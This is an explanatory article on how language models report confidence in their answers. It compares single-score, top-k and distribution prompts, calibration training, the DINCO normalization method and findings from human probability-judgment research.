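GPT-4.1 answered 72.0% of the questions correctly with one score, 71.3% with two guesses and 71.4% with a distribution. Its ECE in the one-score condition was 0.263, barely better than the 0.280 it would have had if it had given every answer 100% confidence.

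The AUROC columns help to separate a change of scale from a gain in information. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760, which no rescaling of a single score could achieve. Qwen3-4B's AUROC rose only from 0.658 to 0.670 while its ECE fell by more than half, so nearly all of its improvement came from a change in the level of its scores.

The distribution also gave the lowest ECE on the questions without options. GPT-4.1's average ECE on those questions was 0.277 with one score, 0.186 with two guesses and 0.100 with a distribution. Its AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.718, a smaller gain than on the multiple-choice tests.

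### What lowers the scores

In one example from the paper, Qwen3-4B answered a nine-option question about advertising rules and chose option I under all three prompts. Asked for one score, it gave 0.98. Asked for two guesses, it gave 0.95 to I and 0.35 to H, a total of 1.30. Asked for a distribution, it began with 0.60 for I, 0.15 for E, 0.10 for H, 0.05 for B and 0.05 for each of the other five. It added these up, got 1.15, and cut those last five scores to 0.02 each to bring the total to 1.

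Wang, Ma and Liu then removed parts of the distribution prompt to see which mattered. Removing "None of the above" worsened calibration on open questions, as described earlier. Removing the requirement that the scores sum to 1 had a larger effect on multiple-choice questions. The models still scored every option, but Qwen3-4B's ECE rose from 0.202 to 0.391, almost the same as with two guesses. GPT-4.1's rose from 0.136 to 0.223, worse than with two guesses.

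Considering every alternative therefore did little for calibration on these tests unless the scores also had to add up to a fixed total. This supports the arithmetic explanation over the one based on new evidence. Results on open questions were more mixed. Even without the required total, a longer list with a "none of the above" entry lowered Qwen3-4B's ECE to 0.435, compared with 0.570 for two guesses and 0.630 for one score.

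If the total is what matters, a program could impose it by dividing the scores afterwards. Wang, Ma and Liu tried this on the scores that the models had given without the requirement:

| Model and questions | ECE: model makes scores sum to 1 | ECE: program divides afterwards | AUROC: model | AUROC: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.202 | 0.145 | 0.670 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.331 | 0.302 | 0.681 | 0.636 |
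| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.136 | 0.109 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4.1, open | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.718 | 0.674 |

Dividing the scores afterwards gave a lower ECE in three of the four rows and a lower AUROC in all four. These figures are averages, and division improved calibration on hard questions but worsened it on moderate ones. On MedXpertQA, where GPT-4.1 was right only about 40% of the time, division gave an ECE of 0.115, compared with 0.290 when the model balanced the scores itself. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.129 and 0.045. Wang, Ma and Liu explain that models give similar scores to several options on the hardest questions, so division lowers the top score a lot and brings it closer to the low accuracy. The lower AUROC suggests that the model adds some information by weighing the candidates against each other that division can't.

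A further test by Wang, Ma and Liu is closer to how people consider the opposite. It uses a longer prompt from earlier work that tells the model to consider alternative approaches and list plausible uncertainties, then asks for a single confidence score. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.301 with this prompt, compared with 0.290 for the short one-score prompt. The longer prompt did help Qwen3-4B, lowering its ECE from 0.647 to 0.455. Asking for a distribution, which makes the model assign probability to the alternatives, worked better for both models, with an ECE of 0.170 for GPT-4.1 and 0.322 for Qwen3-4B.

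### Training the model on its scores

Prompting leaves a model's habits in place, so the difference between prompts might disappear once a model has been trained to report good confidences. Wang, Ma and Liu tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. With $y$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ as the confidence in the answer, the reward was

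$$r = y - (c - y)^2$$

A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence gets −0.64. At a confidence of 0.2, the wrong answer would get −0.04. For the distribution prompt, $c$ is the top answer's score, and any reply whose scores don't sum to 1 gets −1.

Training narrowed the gap between the prompts but didn't close it. Before training, Qwen3-4B's average ECE on the open questions was 0.630 with one score, 0.570 with two guesses and 0.331 with a distribution. After training, it was 0.254, 0.153 and 0.093. AUROC after training hardly differed between the prompts, at 0.742, 0.752 and 0.748, so the remaining advantage was again mostly in the level of the scores.

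Asking for a distribution instead of a single score had a small advantage on the kind of question used in training and a large one on others. After training on HotpotQA, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on new HotpotQA questions was 0.054 with a single score and 0.029 with a distribution. On the medical cases, which it had not trained on, the figures were 0.454 and 0.156. A model that gives a single score can apparently learn the right level of confidence for a familiar task, but that level doesn't carry over to a task where the model is right less often. A developer who trains and uses a model on the same kind of question has less reason to ask for a distribution.

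### Less extreme scores can also be less informative

Jhang's study, published in October 2026, shows a possible drawback of spreading confidence out, though it concerns several estimates for one statement rather than several answers to a question. Jhang gave models short situations, each with a statement and an extra sentence that human annotators had marked as making the statement more or less likely. In a situation of this kind, someone who sees wet ground and people with umbrellas will infer that it has rained, but should become less sure after hearing about a water festival nearby.

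The models gave either one probability for the statement or five probabilities with weights, which Jhang combined into a weighted average. Jhang then measured how many answers were extreme (at most 5% or at least 95%) and how many percentage points the extra sentence moved the probability in the right direction.

| Model | Extreme answers: one estimate | Extreme answers: five estimates | Movement: one estimate | Movement: five estimates |
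|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

Extreme answers became rarer in all 15 configurations that Jhang tested. In the small models, the probabilities also moved much less in response to the evidence, while the larger models lost little or none of this movement. Some of the loss comes from averaging, which pulls scattered estimates towards the middle. Using only the highest-weighted estimate reduced Qwen3-8B's loss from 7.9 to 4.6 points, but it did not help OLMo-2, so averaging can't be the only cause.

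The true probabilities of these statements are unknown, so the study can't show whether the less extreme scores were better calibrated. It does show why a drop in extreme scores is poor evidence of better calibration, particularly for a small model. Scores would look cautious but be of little use if they hardly changed when the evidence did.

### How well calibrated are current models?

The room for improvement depends on how good a single score already is, and in the best recent models it is fairly good. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tests models by asking for one answer and one probability on each of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model has no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

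| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |

Eight of the 15 models had an ECE below 0.10. Five had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. Newer models weren't always better calibrated, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

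Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to give a probability for every option on multiple-choice questions. Across all the question sets, the models gave their preferred answer an average probability of 88% and were right 79% of the time, so scoring every option evidently doesn't remove overconfidence. Their calibration also varied with difficulty, a pattern psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. Models were overconfident on difficult logic questions from law school admission tests, where they were right 58.6% of the time. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

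Michael and colleagues examined this more closely with questions whose true probabilities are known. The prompt gave a person's sex and current age, and the model guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. US life tables supplied the correct chance. On average, the models gave a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the range widened, but not by enough. Models trained to reason at length did much better on this task, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. Michael and colleagues see a parallel with people who consider why they might be wrong, though the reasoning models differ from the others in many other ways.

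In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability of success before trying. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, so they gave some information about which attempts would succeed, even in research mathematics.

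None of these three studies gave the same model both kinds of prompt. Wang, Ma and Liu did, and the most recent model they tested this way was GPT-5-mini, from 2025. Its average ECE over their five question sets was 0.154 with one score, 0.143 with two guesses and 0.104 with a distribution. This improvement is smaller than the one for GPT-4.1.

### Where the gain disappears

The hard-easy effect helps predict when asking for several scores will improve calibration. Lowering the top score helps a model that is overconfident and harms one that is already about right or underconfident. On MedQA, the easiest of the tests that Wang, Ma and Liu used, asking for a distribution lowered the ECE of the three models that answered fewer than 80% of the questions correctly and raised the ECE of the five more accurate models. GPT-4.1, which was right 94% of the time, went from 0.053 to 0.073, and DeepSeek-V3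 went from 0.029 to 0.096.

The scores did, however, become better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC rose for all five of those models, including from 0.679 to 0.812 for GPT-4.1. On easy questions, a system that compares the score with a threshold set from past results could therefore still do better with a distribution, while a reader who takes the score at face value would do slightly worse.

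Mathematics is different because the problem starts with accuracy, which fell when Qwen3-4B was asked for more than one answer. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it solved 73.4% with a single score, 68.4% with two guesses and 67.0% with a distribution. ECE rose from 0.239 with a single score to 0.281 with two guesses and 0.305 with a distribution. Wang, Ma and Liu explain that a solution to a mathematics problem proceeds step by step to one result, and each step is usually either right or wrong. The model therefore has no obvious second answer to give, whereas a question about a singer's first album has several plausible answers.

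The numbers fit this explanation. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.97 for both the single score and the distribution, which suggests that the model gave its top answer nearly all the probability in both cases. If so, the rise in ECE comes entirely from the drop in accuracy. AUROC also fell, from 0.741 to 0.653. Reinforcement learning on other mathematics problems raised accuracy with a distribution back to 74.0% and lowered its ECE to 0.205, slightly better than the 0.229 for a single score after the same training.

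Asking for several guesses with scores that don't have to add up to a fixed total, known as top-k prompting, improves calibration less, and less reliably, than asking for a probability distribution over the answers. In experiments with DINCO, a 2026 confidence method, top-k prompting was sometimes worse than asking for a single score.

A developer can check which case applies by asking for single scores on a few hundred questions with known answers. If confidence is far above accuracy and the questions have plausible rival answers, a distribution that sums to 1 and includes "None of the above" is likely to help. If confidence already matches accuracy, or the task is a calculation, a single score is safer. The developer can also use the same questions to fit a temperature to the single scores. This uses no extra tokens per answer and may correct the overall level of confidence as well as a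 distribution would, but only the distribution might improve how confidence ranks the answers.

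## Should candidates be scored together or one at a time?

Top-k and distribution prompts have the model score all its candidates in one conversation. A program can instead ask about each birth year separately. Suppose the model then gives 0.8 to 1980, 0.7 to 1982 and 0.3 to 1990, a total of 1.8. The usual remedy is to normalize the scores:

$$\tilde{s}_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The three years then get 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17. Michael and colleagues used this formula whenever the probabilities a model wrote for a question's options didn't sum to 1.

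Much of the evidence on separate scoring comes from DINCO, a 2025 method that scores answers one at a time and then normalizes the scores. The normalized scores were usually better than those from top-k prompting. In other experiments, models judged an answer better when they could see the alternatives, so neither way of scoring is best in every case.

### What normalization can change

Dividing every candidate's score by the same total never changes which candidate comes first, so if 1982 is the right year but doesn't have the highest score, normalization won't make the program return it.

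Normalization can change how answers to different questions compare, because each question's scores are divided by their own total. Suppose the program also queries the model about a second actor, and the model scores 1975 at 0.7 and two other years at 0.1 each.

| Answer | Score | Total for the question | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First actor, 1980 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| Second actor, 1975 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 |

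Before the division, 1980 has the higher confidence score. Afterwards, 1975 does, because the other candidates for that question scored so low. Normalization can therefore raise or lower AUROC, unlike temperature scaling.

Dividing by the totals raises AUROC if they tend to be higher on questions the model gets wrong, because it moves wrong answers down the ranking. If the totals vary at random, dividing by them only adds noise.

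### Why separate scores exceed 1

People's probabilities also add up to more than 100%. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average judgments were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which total 164%.

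*Support theory*, which Tversky and Koehler introduced in *Support Theory* (1994), explains totals like this by how people treat possibilities that nobody has named. According to the theory, a person judges a hypothesis A against an alternative B by comparing the strength of the evidence, or *support*, for each:

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

People give a vague alternative like "something else" less support than they would give its parts if they were listed separately. Suppose three birth years have equal support. If each year is judged against the other two by name, it gets 1/3. If each is instead judged against "some other year", and that phrase gets only half the combined support of the two years it stands for, each year gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the three judgments total 1.5.

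When there are only two possibilities, the alternative to each is a single possibility, so the theory predicts that their judged probabilities will add up to 1. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this on 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that a patient would survive the hospital stay, and the other half judged the chance that the same patient would die during it. The average estimates were 78% for survival and 21% for death, a total of 99%.

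This result also suggests that a simpler explanation, that asking about an outcome implies it is plausible, is incomplete. Otherwise, the two-outcome total should have exceeded 100% as well. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this effect may contribute.

The total depends on the evidence. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people one course a student had taken and asked how likely the student was to be majoring in each of four social science subjects. They mixed up the questions and changed the students' names so that nobody would feel obliged to make the answers add up. The four probabilities totalled 1.42 when the course was modern physics, which fits none of the subjects well, and 2.18 when it was statistics, which fits them all. A high total can therefore mean that the evidence supports every candidate without distinguishing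 between them.

*A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz) reports conditions under which people's judgments sum to less than 1 rather than more.

Language models also differ in whether the probabilities they give to separately scored candidates sum to more or less than 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?*, used 160 short texts, each of which had exactly one of three labels, and asked separately whether each label applied. The sum of Jev's three probabilities averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 texts. For Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities were computed from its "yes" and "no" tokens, the sum averaged 0.71 and was below 1 on 132 texts.

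Support theory fits Jev's results only in part. As the theory predicts, Jev's probabilities for a label and for "not" that label summed to 1.05, closer to 1 than the total for three labels. But Li, He and Li traced most of the excess in both totals to Jev's probabilities for single labels, which averaged 0.38 when the correct average is 1/3. This error counts once in a pair and three times in a set of three. The theory also predicts that "B or C" should seem more likely than "not A" because it names the possibilities, but Jev gave "B or C" a lower probability.

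### Suggestibility and the idea behind DINCO

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) proposes that models are *suggestible*, meaning that when a model knows little about a topic, including a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. A model that knows nothing about an actor may therefore give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 in one conversation and 60% to 1990 in another.

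Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produced ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and computed P(True) for each answer separately. If these scores reflected the model's lack of knowledge, their total should have been lower on the questions it got wrong. Some of those totals were close to zero, but the mean and median were higher for wrong answers than for right ones. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. The totals therefore give some information about which answers to distrust.

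In one of their examples, the question was what a character in a James Bond film kept in her cello case, and the reference answer was "A machine gun". Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" with a P(True) of 1.00, but it also gave 1.00 to "A bomb", "A stash of drugs" and "A jar of pickled gherkins". The total, corrected for overlapping answers, was 5.91, so the normalized score for "A gun" was 0.17.

To turn this into a correction, Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that the score $f(c)$ of a claim $c$ is a hidden, undistorted confidence multiplied by a bias β:

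$$f(c) = \beta \, f_{\text{hidden}}(c)$$

They further assume that β is about the same for all the rival answers to one question, and that the hidden confidences sum to 1. Adding up over the rivals then gives

$$\sum_c f(c) = \beta \sum_c f_{\text{hidden}}(c) = \beta$$

The total is an estimate of the bias, and dividing a candidate's score by it recovers the hidden confidence. For the birth year, β is 1.8 and the hidden confidence in 1980 is 0.8/1.8 = 0.44.

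### DINCO step by step

DINCO stands for Distractor-Normalized Coherence, where a *distractor* is a rival answer. The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question, for example with 1980, and produces several distractors. Open models use beam search. For models that reveal only their likeliest tokens, a program swaps one token of the answer for a likely alternative and asks the model to complete the new beginning.
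2. The model scores each answer in a separate prompt, using P(True) or a written percentage.
3. A small second model compares the answers. It does *natural language inference* (NLI), which means estimating whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Its estimates become weights that stop the program from counting an answer twice.
4. The program adds up the weighted scores and divides the score of the model's answer by the total, unless the total is below 1.
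5. The program averages the result with the answer's self-consistency, its share among several sampled answers.

If $c_0$ is the model's answer and the sum runs over the distractors, the divisor in step 4 is

$$\beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\, w_{\text{unique}}(c)\, w_{\text{contra}}(c)\Bigr)$$

The first weight handles duplicates among the distractors:

$$w_{\text{unique}}(c) = \frac{1}{\sum_{c'} P(c' \text{ implies } c)}$$

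The sum includes $c$ itself, so a distractor with no duplicates has a weight of 1, and two distractors with the same meaning have a weight of 1/2 each. The second weight, $w_{\text{contra}}$, is the probability that the distractor and the model's answer contradict each other, averaged over both input orders to the NLI model. It is close to zero for a distractor that rewords the answer.

Suppose the answer 1980 has a score of 0.8, and beam search returns the distractors "1982", "in 1982", "1990" and "born in 1980", with scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. The plain sum of all five scores is 3.3, so the normalized score for 1980 is 0.24. With the weights, each form of 1982 counts half and "born in 1980" has a weight of 0, so the total is 1.8 and the normalized score is 0.44.

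The floor of 1 matters when every answer on the list has a low score. If the three years scored 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, dividing by their sum of 0.4 would raise 1980 from 0.2 to 0.5, even though its original score was low. With the floor, 1980 stays at 0.2. The floor would also leave 1975 at 0.7 in the earlier table.

The last step uses a second source of evidence. The answer a model is most likely to write is often not the one it rates highest afterwards. Among ten beam-search answers per question, Qwen3-8B's most likely answer and its highest-rated answer were the same for only 592 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Researchers call this *generator–validator disagreement*. It means that the likelihoods and the ratings each contain something the other lacks, though it doesn't show which of the two is right more often.

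The program counts the original answer as one of the samples when it computes self-consistency. If two of five further samples also say 1980, the share for 1980 is 3/6 = 0.5, and DINCO's final score is the average of 0.5 and 0.44, or 0.47.

DINCO uses the distractors only to adjust the confidence in the model's first answer, so it doesn't re-rank the candidates. If a program computed the same score for every candidate, the order could change. Dividing every score by one total would preserve the order, but the contradiction weights depend on the answer being scored, so each candidate would have its own total. Averaging with self-consistency can also change the order. For example, a year with a normalized score of 0.39 and a self-consistency share of 0.6 would overtake one with 0.44 and 0.2.

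### How realistic are the assumptions?

DINCO needs a list on which exactly one answer is right. The weights and the floor deal with overlapping answers and with lists that the model rates as implausible, but they don't correct for a strong rival missing from the list. If the model would also have given 0.4 to 1984, the total should have been 2.2, and the score for 1980 should have been 0.36 instead of 0.44.

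The assumption of equal bias is harder to defend. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that chat models are more confident in their own answer than in the same answer attributed to the user. If the first answer has a larger bias than the other answers, dividing by a shared β leaves its score too high. DINCO avoids the most obvious form of this problem because it presents every answer in a new prompt as a "candidate answer", and the model also generated the distractors.

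The score also can't always equal the hidden confidence multiplied by a bias, because a score can't go above 1. If the hidden confidence in 1980 were 0.8 and the bias 1.8, the product would be 1.44, but the score would stop at 1. In the cello example, the bias pushed the scores of at least four answers to 1.00, and dividing those scores by 5.91 can't restore any differences there might have been in the model's hidden confidence.

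Another explanation of the excess would require a different correction. Wang and Stengel-Eskin mention work by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Tom Griffiths, who attribute incoherent probabilities in language models to a prior that the model applies to every judgment. Suppose the true confidences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prior moves each one halfway towards 0.5. The scores would be 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30, which total 1.25. Dividing each score by that total would turn 0.55 into 0.44, which is further from the true 0.6.

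Finally, the method corrects only totals above 1. The floor would leave Qwen3.8-27B's scores unchanged on most of the texts that Li, He and Li used.

### How well DINCO works

Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared the methods on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, minus 86 SimpleQA questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer. DINCO used five distractors and five samples, self-consistency used ten samples, and top-k prompting asked for ten guesses. Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC.

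| Model | P(True) | Top-k | Self-consistency | Normalized P(True) | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TriviaQA* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.538 / 0.596 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.146 / 0.678 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.254 / 0.786 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
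| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.153 / 0.862 | 0.186 / 0.737 | 0.129 / 0.741 | 0.194 / 0.880 | 0.065 / 0.863 |
| *SimpleQA* | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.535 / 0.566 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

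Normalization raised the AUROC of P(True) for all seven models, which supports the idea that the totals are informative. It also lowered ECE for all but Qwen3-32B, which was already the best calibrated of the seven on P(True).

DINCO had the lowest ECE of the five methods for every model except Qwen3-1.7B, where averaging with self-consistency made calibration worse than it was with normalization alone. Top-k prompting was better calibrated than plain P(True) for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1, and worse for the other four models. A result from one model therefore does not reliably predict whether top-k prompting will help another.

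The probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, did about as well as DINCO at ranking answers to the SimpleQA questions and takes much less computation. Its AUROC was 0.800 for GPT-4.1 and 0.773 for Gemini. It was badly calibrated for GPT-4.1, with an ECE of 0.263, and it is hard to use when an answer can be worded in many ways. But a developer who only needs a threshold for short answers might not need distractors.

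Without the weights, the ECE of normalized P(True) for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358, which is worse than not normalizing, and its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.778. The full method worsened less, with ECE rising from 0.097 to 0.130 and AUROC falling from 0.879 to 0.810. Dividing by the total of a raw list of sampled answers therefore risks making the scores worse.

For Qwen3-8B, DINCO needed 32% more computation than self-consistency with ten samples. Increasing the number of samples to 100 used 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO but hardly improved self-consistency, which still performed worse than DINCO. More samples measure more precisely how often the model writes an answer, but they can't show whether it would also accept competing answers.

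DINCO also works on single claims in longer texts. In biographies written by Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.433 for P(True), 0.162 for self-consistency and 0.076 for DINCO.

### When the model returns only text

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version for models that don't reveal token probabilities. It prompts the model for a list of guesses, discards the probabilities that come with them, and gets a written percentage for each guess in a separate prompt.

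With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, this version had an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.605, compared with 0.220 and 0.750 for self-consistency. With Gemini, it had an ECE of 0.079 and an AUROC of 0.697, compared with 0.170 and 0.748 for self-consistency. Self-consistency alone would have been better for a system that uses a threshold, but DINCO would have been better for a reader who takes the confidence score at face value.

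One example suggests a reason for the weak ranking. GPT-4.1 answered 2 when asked how many years a scholar served as Mufti of Tunisia. When asked separately about each number from 1 to 10, it gave eight of them 100% confidence and the other two 80%. The normalized score for 2 was 0.10, which is appropriately low because the model doesn't know the answer. But when a model gives nearly every candidate 100%, the normalized score mostly reflects how many candidates are on the list.

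Written percentages aren't always this poor. On TriviaQA, DINCO had an AUROC of 0.857 for Qwen3-8B with written percentages and 0.879 with P(True).

### The argument against scoring together

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that scoring candidates together hides the inconsistency that DINCO measures. A model that sees the whole list can use simple arithmetic to make its scores add up to 1, as Qwen3-4B did when it lowered its scores for the advertising question. It can do this whether or not it can answer the question correctly.

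Psychologists have raised a similar concern about people. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* points out that someone who gives numeric probabilities for two hypotheses is in effect dividing a 100-point scale, so numbers that sum to 100% may reflect the scale more than how certain the person feels, and could hide a bias. But the paper adds that dividing the scale also draws attention to the alternative, which makes people more likely to weigh the evidence for both hypotheses and could reduce the bias.

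Two other studies of language models support asking separate questions. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) had models estimate the probabilities in 80 Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events depend on one another. According to Wang and Stengel-Eskin, asking about each probability separately and then normalizing worked better than asking for them together. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) had models estimate unknown values from a few observations, either one at a time or all in one reply. Values from a single reply agreed better with one another but fitted the observations less well, because the model based later values on those it had already written.

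The comparison between P(True) and top-k prompting doesn't settle the matter, since one uses token probabilities and the other written numbers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also report separate scores in written form, which makes for a fairer test. These are the TriviaQA results, again with ECE first and AUROC second:

| Model | Together (top-k) | Alone | Alone, then normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.538 / 0.596 | 0.364 / 0.697 | 0.069 / 0.812 |
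| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.146 / 0.678 | 0.226 / 0.773 | 0.183 / 0.825 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.254 / 0.786 | 0.311 / 0.731 | 0.267 / 0.787 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.310 / 0.791 | 0.232 / 0.870 |

Scoring candidates separately and normalizing the scores ranked answers better than scoring them together for three models, and equally well for Gemma. Its calibration was much better for the two Qwen models and slightly worse for the other two.

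Top-k prompting is also a weak example of scoring candidates together. Its scores don't have to sum to 1, so it doesn't hide every inconsistency. Wang and Stengel-Eskin didn't test the full distribution prompt. In tests by Wang, Ma and Liu, that prompt's scores ranked answers better when the model balanced them itself than when a program did the division, which suggests that the model's balancing involves more than simple arithmetic.

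### The argument for showing the rivals

Kadavath and colleagues provided early evidence that seeing other answers helps. Their models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, judged their own answers poorly when they saw only one answer and no worked examples, with P(True) badly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that models struggle to judge their own answers because those answers tend to lie near the border of what the model considers valid.

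Listing five sampled answers in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas" significantly improved these judgments on all three short-answer tasks: trivia, arithmetic and predicting the last word of a passage. The gain was smaller on programming and on school mathematics problems with written solutions, possibly because long solutions are harder to compare than short answers such as birth years.

The samples may have helped by giving the model rival answers to weigh against the proposed one, and by showing how often it gave each answer, since the list keeps repeats. In the example prompt about the third US president, Thomas Jefferson appears twice among the five ideas and everyone else once. Kadavath and colleagues note the resemblance to self-consistency. Part of the gain may therefore come from this frequency information, which DINCO adds by averaging, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the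 value of comparison than it first appears. The results are also from 2022, and current models may benefit less.

Considering rival candidates can correct a judgment only if the list names them. Redelmeier and colleagues gave physicians the case of a young woman with abdominal pain and asked for probabilities that summed to 100%. When the list consisted of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", gastroenteritis got 31% on average. When it also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses, gastroenteritis got 16%. The possibilities covered by "none of the above" on the short list got 50% there and 69% on the long list. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend naming the alternatives to reduce overconfidence. A model that scores a short list ending in "another year" might also give too little probability to the unnamed years, and a total of 1 wouldn't reveal the error.

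Normalizing separate scores doesn't give the same probabilities as asking a model to compare the candidates in a single question. Li, He and Li also asked their two models to choose among the three labels in a single question. Jev's separate scores differed from its single-question probabilities by 0.091 on average, and by 0.096 after normalization. For Qwen3.8-27B, normalization reduced the difference only from 0.131 to 0.085. Li, He and Li advise against mixing probabilities from the two kinds of question in one decision rule. A threshold set on normalized separate scores may be wrong for single-question scores.

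One way to combine the two approaches is to use Kadavath and colleagues' prompt. It doesn't force the scores to sum to 1, so a program can add them up and use the total as DINCO does. Just putting the questions in the same request may not be enough to combine the approaches. When Li, He and Li sent Jev all ten of their questions about a text at once, its probabilities shifted by 0.0116 on average, about as much as when they repeated a single question.

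## Why can a well-calibrated score fail to pick the right candidate?

A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for choosing a candidate, because calibration compares confidence with accuracy over many questions, while the choice depends on comparing scores for one question.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets 95% of its answers right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. If its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones, its scores are perfectly calibrated. If half of the answers are to easy questions, the AUROC is 0.95, which would be excellent for a real model. But all the candidates for any one question get the same score, so a program that uses the scores to re-rank them has to pick one at random.

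A more precise estimate of each question's difficulty wouldn't help choose between candidates. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) proves that, among scores that depend only on the question, the model's chance of success on it gives the highest AUROC. But even that score is the same for every candidate answer to a question, so choosing by it is a random pick. In the paper's data, a random pick did worse than keeping the first attempt, because the alternatives were worse on average.

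### Comparing answers to the same question

Within-question discrimination (WQD) leaves out every comparison between different questions. Let $R_q^+$ be the right answers sampled for question $q$, $R_q^-$ the wrong ones, and $c(a)$ the score of answer $a$. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{a \in R_q^+} \sum_{b \in R_q^-} \bigl([c(a) > c(b)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[c(a) = c(b)]\bigr)}{\sum_q |R_q^+|\,|R_q^-|}$$

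Taubenfeld and colleagues' formula has no half credit for ties. With it, both guessing and the 0.95/0.05 scores get 0.5.

Here is an invented example with two birth-year questions and four sampled answers to each:

| Question | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (actor born in 1975) | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hard (actor born in 1982) | 0.30 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 |

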